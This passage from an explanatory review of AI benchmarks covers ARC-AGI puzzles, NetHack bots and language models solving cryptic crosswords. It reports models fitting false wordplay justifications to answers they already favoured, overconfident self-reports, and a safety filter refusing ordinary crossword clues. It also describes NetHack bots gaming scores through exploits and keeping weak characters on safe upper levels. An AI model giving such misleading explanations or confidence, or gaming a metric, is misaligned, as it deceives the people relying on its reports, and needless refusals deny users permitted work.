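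Mondorf and colleagues also examined Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations after it had read the demonstrations. Puzzles that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to have similar representations, even if they looked different and belonged to different concepts. Programmers put these kinds of operation in their libraries. The researchers haven't shown that the model uses this structure to solve the puzzles.

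*PotARCin* tests whether a model can use a rule in five other ways. The model has to write the rule as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, make a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. A search program that has found the right sequence of operations passes the first two tests automatically, because its rule is already a program that it can run on any example.

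Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved between 63% and 89% of the public training puzzles in the usual format. They passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of those puzzles, and on only 1% to 8% of 50 new ones. Requiring five successes lowers scores, since a model that passed each test 80% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 33% of the time. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning. But some failures were on puzzles for which the same model had written a correct program in another conversation, so it was able to find the rule.

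### Using crude solvers to design a benchmark

The 2020 search programs exposed a weakness in ARC-AGI-1 only after its release. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers tried crude solvers on the puzzle games before release. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell, and must work out both the rules and the goal by playing.

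The crudest solver acts at random. If it can win a level, winning that level is no evidence that a player understood anything. The organisers ran random play for up to a million steps and required that it never beat any level after the first, which serves as a tutorial. They also mapped games as graphs, with points for states and lines for the actions connecting them. From these graphs they could calculate or bound the chance that random play would win a level, and they set a limit of 1 in 10,000. Tutorial levels can be much easier. In one public game, random play has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level.

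Another check compares the lengths of programs that solve the games. The organisers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions put together:

length(joint program) ≤ ½ × (length(program A) + length(program B))

This check targets the weakness that search programs had exploited, since a small library can cover many puzzles only if their solutions share parts. But the threshold is lenient. If two games each need 300 lines of code, a joint program of 300 lines fails the check but one of 310 lines passes, even though the games would share nearly all their logic.

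The scoring also discourages blind search. If a typical successful human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup> for that level, up to a cap. Taking twice as many actions as the human gives a score of 25%, and taking ten times as many gives 1%. Later levels count for more.

Only actions in the game count towards the score, however, not reasoning or running code. Once a system has worked out the rules, it can search through thousands of plans internally without lowering its score. The score therefore penalises trying actions blindly to find out what works, but not searching as a classical planner does, with rules it already has. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition relied on exploration alone. It used a network to predict which actions would change the picture, explored as much as it could and scored 12.58%.

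### When training covers the whole space of puzzles

Comparison with crude solvers can't show whether a model has trained on so many similar puzzles that new ones are hardly new to it. The organisers believe this happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Their evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its written reasoning, referred to the digit 3 as green and the digit 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the benchmark.

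*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could go further. A model generates new puzzles in the ARC style and attempts them, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of puzzles, the training data cover the space of possible rules so densely that a hidden puzzle will usually be close to one the model has practised. The organisers call this a higher-level shortcut. It resembles what T5 did on randomly divided crossword clues, except that the model would reuse rules instead of answers.

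The colour codes are good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material, but weak evidence of this larger process. The public puzzles and their colours are on the web, and the organisers say the exposure may have been incidental. Dense training is also harder to detect than an ordinary shortcut. A model trained across the whole space of puzzles will do well on every hidden puzzle drawn from that space, so its weakness appears only on a different kind of problem. For that reason, the organisers made the 110 private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the 25 public ones.

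### GPT-6 Astra on the new games

In March 2026 the best frontier model on ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the 55 private games that the organisers use to test commercial models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference is in the harness. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories.

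| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored over 96% at every setting, even with no extra reasoning. It did far worse on the same games with the Standard harness, so its main difficulty there was keeping track of earlier work, not discovering the rules. The March scores are more comparable to the 62.7%, because the interface then also carried forward only what the model had written in its replies.

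In the run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public with no special training, and each level's figure counts only the people who finished that level.

This rules out blind search as the explanation. Random play almost never wins these levels, and a system that explored everything would need far more actions than a person who had understood the rules. Astra also could not have copied stored solutions unless the games had leaked. The organisers see a small risk of a leak because testing a commercial model means sending the games to its developer's servers.

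The low action counts don't rule out dense training. Developers have been able to study the public games since the benchmark's release, and a model that had practised on thousands of imitations might recognise a new game's mechanics within a few moves. The organisers tried to make the private games different, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. A new kind of game would be a better test than more games of the same kind.

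Astra's notes give some evidence of how it played. It recorded object positions, the effects of each control and the remaining steps of its plans in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test with a harness that let it run code, it learned each game's rules by playing and wrote small programs that formed a rule-based solver. For a maze with guards, it began with a pathfinding program, added rules for combat and the guards' movements, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize calls the result a step-function change in what frontier models can do but doesn't regard it as proof of general intelligence, partly because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals.

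### NetHack, where hand-written bots led without winning

Hand-written programs also beat learned ones at the computer game NetHack, but nobody concluded from this that the game was easy. The player explores about 50 levels of a dungeon and has to retrieve an amulet and escape with it to win, which players call an ascension. A player who dies starts again in a newly generated dungeon. The game has hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, and a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

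Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) describe a competition between hand-written and neural bots in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*. Each finalist played 4,096 games with a changing set of characters, and since no entry won the game, the median score decided the ranking. Hand-written bots took the first three places. The best of them, AutoAscend, had nearly three times the median score of the best neural entry, RAPH. Even RAPH was mostly hand-written and used a network only for fighting. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) put the gap between the approaches at over four times, possibly because they did not count RAPH as neural.

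AutoAscend consists of strategies that can interrupt one another. It explores until it sees a monster, then fights, and stops fighting if it urgently needs to heal. In combat it scores each of 34 possible actions and takes the best. To avoid starving, it eats safe corpses first, then the food it carries, and prays if it is about to faint from hunger. The programmers could write such plans directly, whereas a network that learns by trial and error has to discover them from rewards that may come thousands of moves later.

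AutoAscend's lead therefore came from its developers' knowledge of the game, as Chollet's argument about hand-written programs would suggest. But AutoAscend still played poorly. Its median score was about 5,300, whereas a win requires at least 12,200 and human winners average almost seven million. On ARC-AGI-1, people found nearly every puzzle easy and hand-written programs solved many of them. In NetHack, the hand-written programs beat the networks but were still far from winning. A hand-built solver's lead shows that explicit rules currently work better than learning on a task, but only its absolute score can show that the task is easy.

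Hand-written programs can take shortcuts too. An earlier bot, BotHack, won NetHack, but *LuckyMera* (2023) reports that it relied mostly on an exploit that the game's developers have since removed. Some entrants in 2021 raised their median scores by keeping weak characters on the upper dungeon levels. These characters avoided dangerous monsters but got no closer to winning the game, and many probably starved as a result.

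Neural methods improved slowly at first. Piterbarg and colleagues trained a network on records of AutoAscend's play and more than doubled the previous best score for a network trained only on recorded games. Enlarging the network and its training data did not close the gap to the best bots. Later language models also did better when code handled the details. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), GPT-5 made 4.64% progress through the game when it could call code-based skills, compared with 1.78% when it had to choose each basic action itself. It also used about a seventh as much text with the skills.

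On 21 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this was the first win by an agent based on a language model. Kenny wrote none of the code. Astra built its own harness, including memory files and programs for the tedious parts of the game, and it had access to NetHack's source code while playing. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, reported a win by the company Antithesis in November.

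Astra won one of its three games, and none of the 2021 bots came close to winning, but the results are hard to compare. Astra played a Valkyrie, one of the easiest characters, and even AutoAscend scored over 30,000 with one Valkyrie in 20. The 2021 bots also had to play the weak characters, and their median scores came from thousands of games rather than three. A fair comparison would give Astra and AutoAscend the same characters in the same dungeons.

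## How language models overtook the rule-based crossword solver

Until 2024, Deits's solver led on the word-initial disjoint split of the *Guardian* clues, where no test answer begins with the same two letters as a training answer. It scored 7.3%, and the best T5 network scored 6.5%. General-purpose language models then passed the solver without any fine-tuning on crossword clues. By October 2026 they were solving championship puzzles without a mistake.

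### Scores on the *Guardian* clues

Sadallah and colleagues tested the first group of these models early in 2024, and Saha and colleagues tested larger ones later that year. All scores in the table are for the word-initial disjoint split.

| System | Help in the prompt | Solved |
|---|---|---:|
| Deits's solver | – | 7.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Ten solved clues | 4.6% |
| ChatGPT | None | 6.6% |
| ChatGPT | Three solved clues | 9.5% |
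| Llama 3 70B | Five solved clues | 6.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Five solved clues | 10.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five solved clues | 18.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | One solved clue with reasoning, best of three answers by vote | 20.85% |

The tests differed between models. The Llama, Claude and GPT-4 Turbo scores come from a random sample of 2,000 test clues, and the prompts differed throughout. ChatGPT beat the solver only when its prompt included solved clues. Mistral's 4.6% is also partly due to how Sadallah and colleagues shortened outputs before marking them. Saha and colleagues required an exact match and got only 1.7% from a version of the same model.

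None of this affects the main result, that GPT-4 Turbo beat the rule-based solver. It led by more than 11 points with either prompt, and the standard error of a score near 20% on 2,000 clues is about 0.9 points. The model also scored 18.5% on *Guardian* clues published after its training ended, so it probably had not memorised many of the older clues.

There are few later results on this split, as later work turned to clues from *The Times*. *A Reasoning-Based Approach to Cryptic Crossword Clue Solving* avoids the *Guardian* collection partly because that dataset doesn't record whether an answer runs across or down, which some wordplay depends on.

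### Letters and explanations in the 2024 models

To handle wordplay, a language model has to learn which letters each token contains. Saha and colleagues tested this by having models count the letters in words and in gibberish strings made by replacing every letter of those words at random. A program that counts characters does equally well on words and gibberish.

| Model | Words | Gibberish |
|---|---:|---:|
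| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.8% | 98.8% |

The researchers suspect that models learn the lengths of common words from text such as online word lists. That would be a shortcut, since it doesn't help with a new string, although gibberish may also be harder to count because it breaks into more tokens. GPT-4 Turbo came close to a general procedure for counting, but it still gave an answer of the wrong length for 26.2% of the *Guardian* clues, a mistake that Deits's solver does not make.

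The models also differed on anagrams. Across 4,000 clues from the *Guardian* and Cryptonite, Llama 3 70B solved 7.2% of all clues but only 2.6% of the anagrams, which suggests that it got most of its right answers from definitions. GPT-4 Turbo solved 21.1% of all clues and 25.0% of the anagrams. There were only about 340 anagrams, so its higher rate on them may be chance, but it clearly did not have Llama's weakness on anagrams.

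Saha and colleagues also checked 100 of GPT-4 Turbo's explanations, using new clues from an easier source, Lovatts Puzzles. GPT-4 Turbo answered 65 clues correctly, and for 48 of those its explanation contained no factual or logical error. The other 17 explanations contained a mistake, such as a false anagram. GPT-4 Turbo may have guessed some of those answers from the definition.

ChatGPT was much further from a working method. In *What Makes Cryptic Crosswords Challenging for LLMs?*, it picked out the definition in 41.2% of 1,000 clues. It named the type of wordplay in at most 44.5% of 200 clues, where guessing among the five types would get 20%. It explained one answer by wrongly claiming that the letters of "pan" and "to cook cheese" rearrange to PARMESAN. Telling it which words were the definition raised its score for solving clues only from 13.4% to 16.2%, so finding the definition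 was not its main difficulty.

### The 2026 *Times* Championship

Two years later, Chatterjee ran Darmok, which combines several language models with dictionary lookups, alongside the human competitors at the *Times* Crossword Championship. A grid with even one wrong or empty square ranks behind every perfect grid, and perfect grids are ranked by speed. Darmok solved all 210 clues in the seven puzzles and was faster than every human in each round. It finished the final in 6 minutes 52 seconds, while the human champion took 10 minutes 5 seconds. Three of the five human finalists made an error.

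Chatterjee then gave single models the same seven puzzles. Each prompt contained a whole puzzle, and each model attempted every puzzle three times, for a total of 630 clues.

| Model | Perfect grids (of 21) | Wrong answers | Blank answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 89 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 1 | 120 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 | 0 | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 0 | 180 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 0 | 0 |

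Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the oldest of the five, the models hardly ever gave a wrong answer. Nearly all their blanks came from attempts that returned nothing. Gemini 4 Argon kept reworking one or two hard clues without progress until it reached its output limit, and a safety filter stopped Claude twice. Chatterjee suggests that common crossword words such as "executed" and "shot" can set off such filters.

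Seven puzzles are still a small sample. A model that failed on 34.8% of such puzzles would have a 5% chance of solving seven in a row, so Astra's perfect record does not rule out a failure rate of, say, one puzzle in ten. Darmok's record is better evidence of reliability. After Chatterjee froze its design in late August, Darmok solved 41 of 43 daily *Times* puzzles perfectly.

### What crossing letters contribute

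These results are not comparable with the 2021 tie between T5 and Deits's solver, because both systems had to solve each clue on its own. In a *Times* grid, crossing answers supply roughly half the letters of each word. Saha and colleagues measured how much such letters help by revealing some of each answer's letters to GPT-4 Turbo. It solved 18.7% of the *Guardian* clues with no letters, 33.7% with a quarter of them, 52.9% with half and 76.3% with 70%.

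A solver gets crossing letters only by answering other clues correctly first. If it gets 18.7% of clues right on its first attempt at the grid, an answer with four crossing letters would have an average of 4 × 0.187 ≈ 0.7 of them correct. If it gets 79.5% right, the average would be about 3.2. A moderate advantage on single clues can therefore become a very large one on a whole grid. When Saha and colleagues tried whole cryptic grids with a budget of 50 cents per puzzle, they got at least half the letters right in only 12% of the puzzles.

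Darmok's first pass allows a closer comparison with 2021. In this pass the models see one clue at a time, with the answer's length and direction but no crossing letters. Chatterjee measured it on 463 clues from 16 *Times* puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 70.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 79.5%. An answer counted only if it arrived within 90 seconds for Gemini or 150 for Claude, and if the model's reported confidence was high enough. Without the confidence rule, Claude scored 81.4%.

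Chatterjee did not run Deits's solver on these 463 clues. The closest available comparison is the solver's score of 5.78% on Cryptonite's harder *Times* clues, less than a twelfth of Gemini's score. The 463 clues are unlikely to have been unusually easy, since half the puzzles came from the two hardest of five difficulty bands, so the difference between the test sets can't account for a gap this large.

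Most of Gemini's failures in the first pass were timeouts. When it did answer, it was right 98.5% of the time. Chatterjee retried 200 of the timed-out calls with a longer limit, and only 38.2% of the answers that took between 90 and 180 seconds were right. This suggests that more time would not have let Gemini solve nearly everything.

### Whether old clues could explain the scores

Memorization of the test clues is not a good explanation for the language models' success. Claude did no better on puzzles published before its training cutoff than on later ones, although the later ones seem to have been easier. The full Darmok system solved 3,844 of 3,876 clues (99.17%) in 132 daily puzzles published after the cutoffs of all its models. It solved 126 of these puzzles on the morning they were published.

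Darmok's design changed during those five months, and its score relied partly on crossing letters and word lists. In the last 43 puzzles, though, it accepted 944 of 1,261 answers in the first pass, before any model was given crossing letters, and all 944 were right. A later step that gives the models past *Times* answers as hints settled only six clues.

New clues can still paraphrase old ones, so a model may solve some of them by reusing old answers. T5-Large solved 56.16% of Cryptonite's clues when it could copy answers from similar training clues. Claude scored much higher, at 79.5%, but it is a far more capable model and may have trained on many more clues, so a better version of T5's shortcut might bring it close to that score. Other evidence is therefore needed to tell whether the models use the wordplay.

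A clue from the championship final is suggestive:

> Wolf trap missing its lowest crosspiece? (5)

The answer runs down the grid. "Trap" gives SNARE, and removing the bottom bar of the E turns it into an F, making SNARF, which means to eat greedily, or to wolf. Claude proposed SNARF in the first pass, with no crossing letters. A solver limited to the usual string operations could not express this step, because it depends on the shape of a letter. But Claude might have reached SNARF from "wolf" and the length, and one clue is not enough to show how Claude usually works.

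### Answering without explaining the wordplay

Darmok's standard prompt makes a model explain the wordplay before giving its final answer. Chatterjee compared this with a minimal prompt that asks only for an answer and a confidence level. The table shows Gemini's results on the 463 clues in the first pass.

| Result | Standard prompt | Minimal prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clues answered | 332 | 385 |
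| Right answers | 327 | 347 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 38 |
| Accuracy when it answered | 98.5% | 90.1% |

With the minimal prompt, Gemini was less accurate on the clues it answered but solved 20 more clues in total. Of the 315 clues it answered under both prompts, it got five right only with the standard prompt and none right only with the minimal one. If the prompts made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 2 × (½)<sup>5</sup> = 6.25%, so this is weak evidence that explaining improves the answer to a given clue.

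Most of the drop has a different cause. These counts mean that at least 28 of the 38 wrong answers were to the 70 clues that Gemini answered only with the minimal prompt. Chatterjee concludes that having to write an explanation reduces guessing. A model that hasn't found wordplay to write down keeps searching until its time runs out.

The minimal prompt also left out advice on solving clues and a reminder to check the answer's length. Removing the advice probably did not cause Gemini's drop in accuracy, because Gemini still scored 98.8% when only the advice was removed. Chatterjee did not test the length reminder separately. For Claude, the minimal prompt lowered accuracy only from 95.0% to 93.0%.

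This experiment shows that Gemini can produce plausible answers without wordplay and usually does not give them when it must explain them. The experiment is weaker evidence that the explanations describe how Gemini found its right answers, because the model does most of its reasoning before it writes them.

A solver's confidence is also evidence of how it reached an answer. A person who has worked out the wordplay can be nearly certain, while one who has guessed from the definition should have some doubt. Claude's reported confidence followed this pattern in the daily puzzles. It was right 99.5% of the time when it reported a confidence of at least 90 out of 100, 84.7% of the time between 80 and 89, and 48.4% between 70 and 79. In the final, the answer to "An exam shortened with new master on friendly terms (5,5)" was MATES RATES. Claude first proposed FIRST NAMES with a confidence of 78,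 an answer that fits "friendly terms" but not the wordplay.

Gemini's reported confidence was much less informative. It was almost always at least 90, and its median was 99 even for the late answers that were mostly wrong.

### Spellings that only the wordplay can settle

Some clues separate wordplay from definition without a researcher altering them. Chatterjee ran Darmok on ten *Mephisto* puzzles from the *Sunday Times*, which use thick bars instead of black squares and many rare words from *The Chambers Dictionary*. It solved 350 of 360 clues, left six blank and got four wrong. Three of the four wrong answers were alternative spellings of the right word. Two of those had only one wrong letter, in a square that no other answer crossed.

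One of these clues was "Spice mix of old — not a word about it locally (8)". The wordplay joins CARD, an old verb meaning to mix, to A-MUM, a Scots word for keeping silent, and gives CARDAMUM. Darmok entered the familiar spelling, CARDAMOM. Both spellings name the same spice, have eight letters and fit all the crossing letters, so those parts of the evidence cancel in Bayes' rule:

P(CARDAMUM | clue) / P(CARDAMOM | clue) = [P(wordplay | CARDAMUM) / P(wordplay | CARDAMOM)] × [P(CARDAMUM) / P(CARDAMOM)]

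The last ratio compares how common the two answers are, and it strongly favours the familiar spelling. For a solver that applies the wordplay strictly, P(wordplay | CARDAMOM) is zero, which rules out CARDAMOM however familiar it is. Darmok's answer means its models either failed to work out the wordplay or applied it loosely.

Other examples point to flexibility. In "Urge hounds over area by previously clear space (6)", the wordplay is HALL ("clear space") followed by O ("over") and A ("area"), which makes HALLOA. The models chose the more familiar HOLLOA and justified it with a dialect word, "holl". In a *Times* clue for PAUPERIZE, PRIZE ("value") goes around the rest of the answer. In one run Claude entered PAUPERISE, claiming that PRISE was a variant of PRIZE. In both cases the models adjusted the wordplay to fit an answer they already favoured. A model did the same when it wrote proofs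 for wrong answers in Chatterjee's audit of an automatic wordplay checker.

The third *Mephisto* error is weaker evidence. The clue gives RIEVE if the solver reverses EVER before inserting I, but REIVE, which Darmok entered, if the solver inserts the I first. Chatterjee considers the wording ambiguous.

Lack of time does not seem to explain the HALLOA error. When Chatterjee raised the limit to ten minutes per call on the two puzzles with the lowest scores, Darmok found three of the five answers it had missed, but not HALLOA.

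A different failure occurred on the clue "Setting last of puzzles put out by Times in competition (7)". The solver has to replace the S in CONTEST ("competition"), which is the last letter of "puzzles", with X, the multiplication sign ("times"). This gives CONTEXT, which means "setting". In two attempts, Gemini 4 Argon identified both CONTEST and the substitution, but answered CONTEST without making the substitution.

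These errors show that the models sometimes let familiarity override the wordplay, but not how often. Measuring the rate would require counting all the clues with two possible spellings, including those the models got right, and Chatterjee reports only the errors. A better test would use pairs of clues such as the invented "Colour for unruly Gary (4)" and "Colour for unruly gyre (4)", where the letters of "Gary" make GRAY and those of "gyre" make GREY. A solver that followed the wordplay would get both clues in each pair right, while one that relied on the definition and always preferred the same spelling would get only one, however well it knew the word.

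### Repeating the 2021 tests

Chatterjee's study does not include the 2021 tests that changed the names in anagram clues, removed the enumerations or kept test answers out of training. Changing the names would be the most informative test to repeat. T5 still gave the original answer to 7.0% of the clues after the change, when the letters could no longer form it. A current model that follows the wordplay should decline to answer such a clue or report low confidence. If it still gave the original answer with high confidence, it would have to be using the definition or a remembered clue.

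Removing the enumerations would reveal less, because both T5 and Deits's solver lost accuracy without them. It could still show how much a model depends on the answer's length to choose between candidates it can't confirm by wordplay.

Answer-disjoint splits are impractical for models that have already trained on much of the web, but researchers could use Darmok's list of past *Times* answers to compare how models do on new clues whose answers have appeared before and new clues whose answers haven't. The list includes only answers from puzzles older than the one Darmok is solving. Researchers would have to compare the models' first-pass scores, because the full system missed only two of the last 1,261 clues, which is too few errors to compare.
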